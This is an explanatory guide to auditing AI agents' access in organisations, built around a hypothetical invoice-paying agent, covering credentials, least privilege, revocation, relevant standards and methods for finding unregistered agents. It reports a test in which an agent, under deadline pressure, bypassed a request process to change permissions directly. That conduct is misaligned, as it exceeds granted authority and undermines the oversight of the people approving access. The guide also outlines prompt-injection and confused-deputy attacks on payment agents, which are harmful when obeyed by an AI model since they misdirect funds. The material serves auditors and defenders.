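# Testing least privilege and access revocation for AI systems in organisations

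## What is being tested when an AI system's access is audited?

In an access audit of an AI system, an auditor examines what the system can reach and do inside an organisation's computers. Companies and public bodies now give AI systems accounts, keys and tokens that let them read data and carry out work in other software. The auditor compares that access with what someone in the organisation approved, looks at how the organisation handles the most dangerous parts of it, and checks that the organisation can revoke it. Most of the method and nearly all of the vocabulary come from older audits of employees' accounts and conventional software.

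Agents cause most of the difficulty. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only replies in text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a typical agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and some means of planning, and intended to run without continuous human intervention.

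Suppose a company uses such an agent to handle small invoices from its suppliers. The invoice agent reads the mailbox where invoices arrive, looks up each supplier in a database, and releases payments of up to €2,000. It can start a second agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of the checking, such as comparing the bank details on an invoice with those on file. For this work, the invoice agent holds a 60-minute access token, a refresh token and an API key to the supplier database.

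### Identities, permissions and credentials

When the invoice agent asks the payment service to send €1,400 to a supplier, the service must check who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party is allowed to do what it asks (authorisation). Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined both terms much as security staff use them today. It also defined the "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The service or gateway that allows or refuses an action is the enforcement point.

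An AI identity is the account or other record by which other systems recognise an AI system. Each permission attached to it is a right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, so reading messages in the invoice mailbox is one permission and deleting them is another. An identity can also get permissions through roles, groups and delegations, and a denial elsewhere may cancel some of them, so no single list shows everything the identity can do. Its effective permissions are the ones it has after all of these are taken into account. If an administrator once added the invoice agent to the "finance staff" group to get it working, its effective permissions include whatever that group can do.

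Permission for one step does not imply permission for the next. In their survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that access to a document need not include permission to send it. They also distinguish the tools an agent can call from the actions it may take. The invoice agent has a payment tool, for example, but that does not establish which payments the company has authorised.

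A credential is a secret or signed object that proves identity or carries authority. The crudest kind in common use is the API key, a fixed string that one program sends with each request to another program's interface (API). In its 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that such a key does not prove identity. Any person or service with a copy can call the interface, and the key typically gives access to all of it. So the company may have approved the invoice agent to look up suppliers while the key also lets it change a supplier's bank details.

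An access token is usually short-lived, and its holder presents it with each request. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the printing service a password, the user signs in to a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for this purpose. OAuth is the family of standards that defines this exchange. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) also provided for the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire.

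Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A certificate, which is a signed document tying a name to a cryptographic key, is harder to misuse because the holder proves possession of the matching private key without sending it. The security of any signed credential also depends on the key used to sign it. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

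The invoice agent's three credentials behave quite differently over time.

| Credential | What it opens | When it stops working by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | The invoice mailbox and the payment service | After 60 minutes |
| Refresh token | Nothing directly; it yields new access tokens | Much later than the access token |
| API key | The supplier database | Never; someone has to delete or replace it |

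The access token in the top row lasts an hour at most, but the refresh token is stored beside it, and anyone who copies both can keep renewing access. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the firm KloudStax, calls a refresh token kept in the agent's own environment "a long-lived secret by another name". An auditor who records only "60 minutes" therefore understates how long a thief could have access.

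### An identity of its own, or a borrowed one

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, supports two ways for an agent to act for a person. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its token records that it acts on behalf of someone else, such as a finance clerk. In impersonation, the token identifies only the clerk. As Jones put it in a draft of the standard, the agent is then indistinguishable from the clerk within that context, so the receiving service appears to be dealing with the clerk. People often let agents impersonate them without using any standard, by giving the agent their password or running it under their own account on their laptop.

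When an agent borrows a person's account, it inherits everything that person can reach, and an auditor can no longer rely on the logs to show who did what. Borrowing an administrator's account is worse. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner's article in Biometric Update, describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared admin account, the grant looks legitimate because an administrator's account made it. Months later, nothing in the log shows that Emily asked for access or whether anybody approved it.

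Thakker's rule for choosing is sensible. An agent that does a job for the business runs as itself, with only the permissions that job needs. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries the person's identity too, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. If the agent may release payments up to €2,000 and the clerk who asked may release only €500, the limit for that request is €500. The invoice agent works for the company, not for a particular clerk, so it should run as itself.

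Official and industry advice is that each AI agent should have its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. They also want operators to keep a registry of agents and compare it periodically with the agents actually running. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) requires each agent to have a distinct identity with its own lifecycle and accountability. Under NIST's ten design tenets of October 2026, every agent is an accountable identity that can be traced back to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

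A separate account is not enough, however. Many organisations would treat the invoice agent's account as a service account, the kind that ordinary software runs on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this repeats the worst practices associated with service accounts, in which developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration files and attach permissions that no one reviews again. Permissions that stay in force whether or not a task needs them are known as standing access. Instead, the paper proposes an identity document valid for minutes, plus a token naming the person, the task, the permitted actions and an expiry. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) says an organisation can tie identity to a user, an agent or a single task. Auditors can learn more from each log entry when identities are narrower, but the organisation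 then has more identities to track. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous copies.

### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

Auditors judge all this access against a standard that is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of programs that anyone has to examine when a question about misuse comes up. The second reason is directly relevant to auditing the invoice agent. If only one identity can release small payments, auditors who find an unexplained small payment know where to start looking.

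Least privilege is at least workable for conventional software, because programmers have fixed the sequence of calls in the code and a patient reader can list the operations it requires. An agent chooses its sequence of calls while it runs. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses the data to another party and so requires an additional permission. Both routes complete the job, so somebody has to decide which routes are acceptable before anyone can say which permissions are necessary. Similarly, the invoice agent could confirm a supplier's details from the database or by writing to the supplier, and only the second needs permission to send mail. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and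 colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

Granting an agent broad permissions to avoid interruptions is risky because agents use the permissions they have. In the same Biometric Update article, the writer's team was testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though no one had attacked it or told it to do so. This is a single anecdote, but it fits NIST's warning that agents may try several paths to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.

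An agent's speed makes each mistake larger. The €2,000 limit caps the size of a single payment but not the number of payments. A clerk who misreads a rule might release a few wrong payments before a colleague notices, whereas an agent that misreads the same rule can work through the whole mailbox before anyone notices.

An audit also tests delegation, in which a person or agent passes some authority to another agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a chain in which a primary agent splits up a task and assigns the pieces, ideally under authority first granted by a human. Each step in the chain must narrow the permitted actions, a rule that *AI Identity* calls scope attenuation. For example, a sub-agent that compares bank details needs to read supplier records but not to release money. If the invoice agent passes along its own access token, the sub-agent can do both.

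Least privilege also cannot stop an agent from being tricked into misusing access it needs for its job. Paying a forged invoice for €1,900 is within the invoice agent's permissions, and so would be a payment prompted by instructions hidden in an email. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little access gets a trusted program to use its greater access for them. The Australian Signals Directorate outlines a similar scenario, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs record this activity under a trusted identity. Tighter permissions would not have prevented the takeover, but they would have limited the damage.

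### What the auditor does

Auditors test controls, which are measures an organisation relies on to prevent or detect something unwanted. Suppose a finance manager reviews the invoice agent's permissions every quarter and removes any that it no longer needs. The auditor tests the control's design by asking whether this review, carried out as written, would catch an excessive permission. It would not if the manager sees only a list of role names, with no indication of what each role permits. The auditor also tests operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked in practice throughout the period under audit. This requires records of the four quarterly reviews and proof that the removals took effect. Even a well-designed review would fail this test if nobody followed it in the third quarter.

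Checking every item is often impractical, so auditors draw a sample from the full list of items, called the population. Sampling depends on that list being complete. If the company's list of AI identities omits an agent that a developer set up last spring, no sampling method can select it.

Internal auditors work for the organisation and usually report to its board or audit committee. External auditors come from an outside firm and write for people who cannot check the systems themselves, such as shareholders, customers or regulators. Security teams run many of the same tests without issuing a formal opinion. An audit differs from a team checking its own work mainly in its independence, so the engineer who set up the invoice agent's permissions should not also certify them.

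### The three claims

An organisation that gives an AI system access makes three claims about it, whether or not they are written down, and an access audit tests each one.

An access audit tests, among other things, whether the effective permissions of the AI system's identity are exactly those approved by someone with the authority to approve them. Zhou and Zhang stress that a completed task does not establish that the agent stayed within its delegated authority, and they want evaluators to examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as observed behaviour. An invoice agent may have paid every supplier correctly for a year and still fail the audit because its API key would have let it rewrite the supplier database at any time.

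An audit also tests whether the organisation controls privileged access and can show that it does. Privileged access is access that can change other identities' rights, security settings, production systems, money or large amounts of sensitive data. The invoice agent has privileged access because it can release money, even though its payments are small. The auditor expects extra restrictions on that power, and records from which an outsider could work out who or what released a given payment, when, and under whose authority.

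Last, the audit tests whether the organisation can withdraw access in time. Revocation means withdrawing access before it would have ended by itself, and revocation time runs from the decision to withdraw until no protected system accepts an action under that access. When an administrator disables the invoice agent's account, revocation may still be incomplete, because the API key to the supplier database may still work, as may any access the agent gave its sub-agent just before.

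## What do laws, standards and audit schemes require?

Auditors measure access against criteria, which are written statements of what an organisation ought to be doing. For the invoice agent, the criteria could come from a statute, a standard, a contract or official advice. Most of these documents call for someone to approve access, limit it and remove it when the need ends. They differ much more in who can enforce them than in content, and several of the most widely used do not mention AI.

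### Who can enforce what

Supplier invoices often contain personal data, such as the name and bank account of a sole trader, so a company in the European Union that lets an AI agent read them has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and a process for regularly testing whether those measures work. It doesn't specify how to review access or how long tokens should last, so the company decides what is appropriate and may later have to defend that decision to a regulator.

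Companies adopt certifiable standards voluntarily, usually because customers ask for the certificate. An independent certification body audits the company and can withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the standard. People often mention SOC 2 alongside these standards, but it results in a report instead of a certificate. An accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and gives its opinion in the report, which customers can read.

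Contractual schemes bind businesses through a chain of agreements. For example, businesses that handle payment cards follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, because their banks and the card brands require it. Guidance is not binding by itself, but an auditor can test against it once a company adopts it as internal policy or a customer writes it into a contract.

A text can also be mandatory for some organisations and optional for others. US federal agencies have to use NIST's control catalogue, while a private company can adopt as much of it as it likes. The same catalogue applies to cloud providers that sell to those agencies, through FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services. Before testing the invoice agent, an auditor needs to know which texts bind the company and which it has chosen to follow.

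### The NIST catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sets out requirements for managing accounts in control AC-2. An organisation must define which types of account it allows, assign account managers, specify each account's privileges and have somebody approve requests for new accounts. It must also monitor how accounts are used, review them at a frequency it chooses, and notify the account managers when an account is no longer required. NIST lists service accounts as an example of an account type, so AC-2 covers the invoice agent's account.

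AC-6, the least-privilege control, permits only authorised access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". One of NIST's numbered enhancements to AC-6 requires periodic reviews of whether each privilege is still needed. Another, AC-6(8), stops specified software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. NIST is concerned that users could otherwise indirectly gain more power than they were assigned. If the clerk with the €500 limit can prompt the invoice agent to pay €1,900, the company has in effect raised that limit. AC-6(8) addresses this form of the confused deputy problem.

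PS-4 fits agents less well. It applies when a person's employment ends, and requires the organisation to disable that person's system access within a set time and revoke the credentials associated with them. An agent has no employment to end, so retiring one does not trigger PS-4. The control still matters for the people around the agent. If the developer who created the API key to the supplier database resigns, the company might argue that the key belongs to the agent and not to the developer, but the developer may have kept a copy.

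AC-2 covers part of this gap. It requires a process for changing the credentials of shared accounts when somebody leaves the group that uses them. An enhancement to AC-2 requires the organisation to disable accounts that have expired, are inactive or are no longer linked to a user. AC-3(8) requires the organisation to enforce revocation according to its own timing rules. An auditor assessing an agent would do better to rely on these than on PS-4.

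Many of the NIST controls leave values to be "organization-defined", such as how often to review accounts (AC-2) or how quickly to disable access (PS-4). If a company has never set a value, the auditor has nothing to measure against, and that is itself a finding. Sometimes another body sets the values. The U.S. Department of Education (2025) maintains an access standard that combines the NIST controls with the department's own values. AC-6(8) prevents specified software from running with higher privileges than its user, and FedRAMP's *Access Control* specifies any software except software that is explicitly documented. A cloud provider whose agent has higher privileges than the person prompting it therefore needs to have documented the exception.

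The catalogue's latest major update, release 5.2.0 in August 2025, focused on the security and reliability of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025), not on agents.

### Turning one control into a test

A companion publication, SP 800-53A, explains how to check whether an organisation has implemented the controls. The current revision (NIST, 2022) replaced the 2014 version in January 2022. *Assessment Cases Overview*, an archived NIST guide, lists SP 800-53A's three methods as examine, interview and test. Assessors examine documents, settings and records, interview the people responsible, and test mechanisms by running them and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

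For AC-6, the assessor has to determine whether the organisation allows only authorised and necessary access. *AC*, a third-party copy of NIST's data on access controls, lists the material to examine, including the access policy, the list of assigned privileges, configuration settings and audit records. The assessor also interviews staff, including administrators and whoever decides what the least privileges are, and tests the mechanism that enforces those privileges.

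Applied to the invoice agent, the wording of AC-6 breaks down like this.

| Wording in AC-6 | Question about the invoice agent | How the auditor answers it |
|---|---|---|
| "authorized accesses" | Did someone with authority approve each permission? | Examine the approval record and compare it with the settings in the mailbox, payment service and supplier database |
| "necessary" for "assigned" tasks | Does paying small invoices require this permission? | Interview the finance manager who owns the work and the engineer who set up the agent |
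| "allowing only" | Do the systems refuse everything else? | Test by using the agent's API key to try to change the bank details of a dummy supplier |

A negative test attempts a forbidden action to confirm that the system refuses it. Suppose the approval record permits the agent to look up suppliers, and the finance manager confirms that it never needs to edit them. The auditor then tries the key on the dummy record, and the bank details change. The record correctly describes what the company intended, and the manager is right about what the work requires, but the database doesn't enforce the restriction. Only the negative test showed that AC-6 had failed.

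The test also depends on how the company has described the task. An auditor can rule permissions in or out if the description is "pays approved supplier invoices up to €2,000", but "handles invoices" would justify almost anything. AC-6 refers to users and "processes acting on behalf of users", while the invoice agent runs under its own identity. The control still covers the agent, because NIST's discussion of it extends least privilege to system processes generally.

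When NIST announced the draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it wrote that assessments "are not about checklists" or simple pass/fail results. NIST also calls the published procedures a starting point that assessors can tailor. For an agent, sensible tailoring would mean covering every tool it can call, including ones it has never used.

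### ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and PCI DSS

ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is the main international standard for managing information security. Its Annex A describes each control in a sentence or two, with much less detail than NIST. Control 5.15 requires rules for access, and 5.16 requires organisations to manage identities throughout their life cycle. Control 5.18 requires them to grant, review, change and remove access rights in line with their own policy. Control 8.2 requires them to restrict and manage privileged access, and 8.3 requires them to restrict access to information. The annex does not name AI, but these controls apply to an AI identity as well as to a person's account.

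The certificate covers a management system with a stated scope, so a certificate for a company's customer support platform is not evidence about an agent in its finance department. Even within the scope, a company may leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission in its Statement of Applicability. An auditor who is offered the certificate as evidence about the invoice agent should ask for both the scope and the Statement of Applicability.

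In SOC 2, the relevant criteria are CC6.1 to CC6.3. CC6.1 requires technical protection against unauthorised access to information assets. CC6.2 covers registering and authorising users before they receive credentials, and removing the credentials when the authorisation ends. CC6.3 covers granting, changing and removing access according to roles and responsibilities, taking account of least privilege and the separation of duties. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, so it is much more useful for assessing controls on an agent that ran all year.

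CC6.2 is written about users, so an audit against it can miss AI agents. If a company registers employees in its personnel system and agents in a developer's spreadsheet, the accounting firm may draw its sample only from the personnel system. The report would then show a clean result for CC6.2 even though the firm tested no AI identities. A reader can check by asking which population the firm sampled.

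PCI DSS 4.0.1 addresses software more directly. Requirement 7.2.5 covers application and system accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. The organisation must give these accounts only the privileges the application needs to operate, and limit their access to the systems that specifically require it. Under 7.2.5.1, it must review that access at intervals it sets through a risk analysis, correct anything inappropriate, and have management acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Requirement 8.6 restricts people from logging in through these accounts and forbids writing the passwords for such logins into scripts or source code.

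An agent that settles invoices by bank transfer and never handles card data would probably fall outside PCI DSS, but the company could still adopt the standard's wording. That wording fits an agent's circumstances more closely than the other older texts described here, because it covers accounts that no employee operates and still makes a manager responsible for what each account can do.

### Texts written for AI systems

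The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published the most specific official advice on agents in May 2026. They advise organisations to give an agent only the privileges its task needs, to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete, and to withdraw elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should not start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The agencies also recommend regular audits of identity and privilege changes, and extra checks on privileged actions.

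The agencies' guidance recommends using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent releases company money, which is hard to describe that way, even at €2,000 a time. The company would not break any rule by continuing to use the agent, because the guidance is general advice. But if the company has committed to following the guidance in its own policy, an auditor could fairly ask who accepted the departure from it and why.

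The agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. They also warn that the relevant standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous software. The recommendation and the warnings seem right. The PS-4 example above shows how governance designed for people can fail, since a rule triggered by a resignation cannot retire an agent.

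NIST is working on the gap but has not yet produced requirements. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Besides the question about least privilege for unpredictable agents, NIST asks in the paper how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to keep tamper-proof logs of their actions. The paper lists existing standards that might help, including SCIM, a protocol for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems at once. Its initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

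The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. NIST plans a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to demonstrate how organisations can identify, authenticate and authorise agents. The project is intended to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which would be useful to engineers but which an auditor could not treat as a rule.

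The project closest to auditors' needs is NIST's set of overlays for SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the general catalogue to a particular kind of system. For agents, it could specify how controls such as AC-2 apply to an identity that starts sub-agents. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep the old name, so searches should cover both.

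NIST proposes separate overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems, but had published neither as of the October update. The project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. A supplier who claims that its agent "complies with the NIST agent overlay" is therefore citing a document that did not exist at that date.

Private and international bodies have moved faster, though their work varies in its relevance to access. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is a certifiable standard for managing AI. Its controls include assessing the impact of AI systems, documenting the data and tools they use, keeping event logs and using systems as intended. It has no access controls as detailed as those in ISO/IEC 27001, so a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is weak evidence that the invoice agent's permissions are right. The record of intended use still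 helps an auditor judge which permissions are necessary.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, released in July 2025, is a voluntary catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 domains. One domain covers identity and access management and builds on the Alliance's earlier catalogue for cloud services. The matrix divides responsibility among parties such as the model provider, the application provider and the customer. This helps when a vendor hosts an agent and the vendor and customer each assume that the other is reviewing the agent's access.

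AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a private certification scheme for AI agents. Its requirements include limiting the data and systems an agent can reach and restricting unsafe tool calls, and it combines a review of controls with technical testing. Of these three, it comes closest to testing what the invoice agent can actually do. But it has a much shorter track record than SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, so a customer would have to decide how much weight to give the certificate.

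### The EU AI Act and the claim about Article 14

The EU AI Act is binding law, but most of its demanding provisions apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems built into regulated products or used in listed areas, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Articles 14, 15 and 26 would normally apply to an agent that screened job applicants, but not to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

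Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter how the system behaves. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

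None of these articles sets a rule on least privilege or revoking credentials, but their requirements partly overlap with these controls in practice. For example, if someone pressed the stop button and a sub-agent kept working with a token it already held, the provider would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective.

Article 14 does not require organisations to prove that every AI-driven action was authorised at the time it occurred, although Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog, says it will. The article's nearest provision concerns remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This check does not cover whether a token was still valid.

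Kolhe also cites the wrong penalty. Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover apply to practices the Act prohibits outright, while breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity management software.

The post does contain a good audit question. An agent read customer data on day 45, although its task ended on day 10 and the employee behind it left on day 30, and the auditor asks to see the authorisation. A company should be able to produce it. The auditor can ask for it under AC-2 or CC6.2, which both cover access that is no longer needed, without relying on the AI Act.

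Kolhe's post gives 2 August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to apply under the Act as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. That proposal was still pending when the post appeared in February 2026, so a company planning around these articles would need to check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

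The table sets out the status of each text and what an organisation would have to show under it.

| Text | Status | What the organisation must show | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Binding EU law | Security appropriate to the risk, regularly tested | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | Binding EU law for high-risk systems | Effective human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring and logs | Yes |
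| NIST SP 800-53, AC-2, AC-6 and PS-4 | Mandatory for US federal agencies, voluntary for most others | Approved and necessary access, reviews, removal within a set time | Not in these controls |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Certifiable standard | Identities and access rights managed from creation to removal | No |
| SOC 2, CC6.1 to CC6.3 | Independent accountant's report | Authorised access, least privilege, removal of credentials | No |
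| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Contractual, for card data | Least privilege and periodic review for application and system accounts | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Certifiable standard | A managed process for AI risks, intended use and event logs | Yes |
| AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary catalogue | Whichever controls the organisation adopts, including access controls | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | Private certification | Limits on an agent's data, systems and tool calls | Yes, agents |
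| Guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Advice | Nothing, unless a policy or contract adopts it | Yes, agents |
| Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | Consultation, now closed | Nothing | Yes, agents |
| COSIS overlays from NIST | In development; no agent overlay as of 20 October 2026 | Nothing yet | Yes, agents |

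## How do auditors find every AI identity and what it can do?

An auditor can only test the AI identities they know about. Suppose a company's register of AI identities has 70 entries, and the auditor tests 25 of them and finds that someone approved every permission. That is decent evidence about the whole register, but even testing all 70 entries would provide no evidence about agents missing from it, which are more likely than most to have access that nobody approved.

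Auditing bodies dealt with this problem long before AI agents. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, says in *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* that the population an auditor samples from is also what the auditor wishes to draw conclusions about. Here the auditor would be sampling from the register but drawing conclusions about the whole company. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, notes that confirming the customer debts a company has recorded will not reveal debts it never recorded.

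The auditor therefore also searches the company's systems for AI identities and checks whether each one has an entry in the register.

### Where to look

It is best to take each list directly from the system that holds it, because staff asked to name the company's agents will probably repeat the register. The table covers seven places to search. An identity provider is the service accounts use to sign in to the company's other software. A tool server is a program that provides tools to an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

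| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Accounts and applications that sign in through it | Keys and accounts created directly in another service |
| Cloud service accounts | Accounts that programs use in the company's cloud environments | Cloud environments that a team opened on its own; agents hosted by a vendor |
| Third-party app grants | Apps that employees have allowed to read their email, files or other data | Apps that use a password or API key instead; how many agents share one grant |
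| Model-provider keys | Programs that call a language model at the company's expense | Agents whose vendor pays for the model; models on the company's own hardware |
| Tool-server configurations | Tools and credentials that an agent is set up to use | Agents built inside another firm's platform; files on laptops that nobody searched |
| Secret scans | Keys and tokens left in code, settings and documents | Credentials stored anywhere the scan does not reach |
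| Spending records | Subscriptions and card payments to AI vendors | Free tools; AI features in software the company already buys |

The identity provider would show the invoice agent's account, but not its API key, because the supplier database issued that key. A secret scan might find the key in the agent's settings. Several of these sources also don't distinguish agents from ordinary software. A service account named "ap-sync-02" could belong to a nightly backup or to an agent that moves money. If the program using that account also uses a model-provider key, the auditor has good reason to look closer.

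Agents that run under an employee's login are the hardest to find. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports data that the security vendor Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Employees build agents inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools. These agents often use the OAuth grant or API key of whoever built them, so the identity provider has no new account to list, and the logs show only the employee's name. Security software on company laptops misses the agents because they run on the platform's servers. Monitoring the company's network misses their data because it passes directly from one cloud service to another.

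Among organisations in that data with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms. Nudge Security's customers may not be typical, and its product counts only the agents it detects.

The auditor has to find agents of this kind by opening each platform's administration page and listing the agents by creator. App grants are worth checking too, since a grant in a sales manager's name may belong to an agent that the manager built and forgot. Some employees give an AI tool their password, which creates no grant. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 16% of workers reported sharing login credentials with AI tools. An auditor might spot a shared account from its behaviour, such as hundreds of requests a minute or activity through the night.

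Auditors could start where respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026) most often found unknown agents: internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Workflows created by developers and software with built-in automation came next, at 40% each.

### Estimating what both lists miss

A search shows how many identities the auditor found, but not how many it missed. A method called capture-recapture can estimate the number missed, using two lists of the same population and a count of the items on both. Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a Danish fjord, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, and researchers now use it to check whether official registers are complete.

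As an illustration, suppose the auditor compiles a cloud list of 80 AI identities from the company's cloud service accounts, and a key list of 60 from its model-provider keys. The two lists have 48 identities in common. The key list therefore includes 48 of the 80 identities on the cloud list, or 60%. If an identity's presence on one list has no bearing on its chance of being on the other, the key list should include about 60% of all the company's AI identities. Its 60 entries would then be 60% of 100. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

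**80 × 60 / 48 = 100**

The auditor has seen only 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different identities, so the estimate is that eight are on neither list.

That estimate depends on the lists being independent, and they may well not be. If the company's setup procedure creates a service account and a model-provider key together, agents that went through it will be on both lists, while agents built informally may be on neither. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the company has 120 AI identities. Independent lists of 80 and 60 would share about 40 of them (80 × 60 / 120). If the setup procedure raises the overlap to 48, the formula gives 100 (80 × 60 / 48), and the auditor expects eight missing identities when there are 28.

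The estimate can also be too high. If the cloud list mostly covers engineering and the key list mostly covers marketing, they might share only 24 identities, and the formula would give 200. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both effects in disease records. For AI identities, an underestimate seems more likely, because a well-run setup process tends to put an agent on every list at once.

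An auditor cannot tell from two lists alone whether they are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. A third list, perhaps from spending records, lets the auditor check some of the dependence, but not all of it. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated populations of 5,000 patients and three surveillance systems that each detected some of them. In some of the eight scenarios, one system passed cases on to another, much as an identity provider might automatically create accounts in a cloud service. Each of the five estimation methods was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complicated scenario, methods that let one detection affect the chance of another gave estimates within 20–30% of the true total.

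Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) go further in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They argue that any such estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen items relate to the seen ones, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Two models can fit the same lists equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. They conclude that nobody should produce an estimate from a particular set of lists without an assumption that can be justified for those lists.

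Matching errors also distort the estimate. The invoice agent might be "invoice-agent" on one list and "svc-finance-07" on the other. If the auditor fails to match six of the 48 shared identities, the formula becomes 80 × 60 / 42, which gives about 114 instead of 100. Wrongly matching two different agents makes the estimate too low. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of deaths in Yemen, describes the same risk with common personal names.

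The formula also leaves out agents that could not have appeared on either list, such as those running under an employee's login on a vendor's platform. The auditor should therefore report 92 as the number found and treat the other eight as a reason to keep searching. Even if the estimate were close to the number found, the list could still be incomplete.

### Reconciling the register

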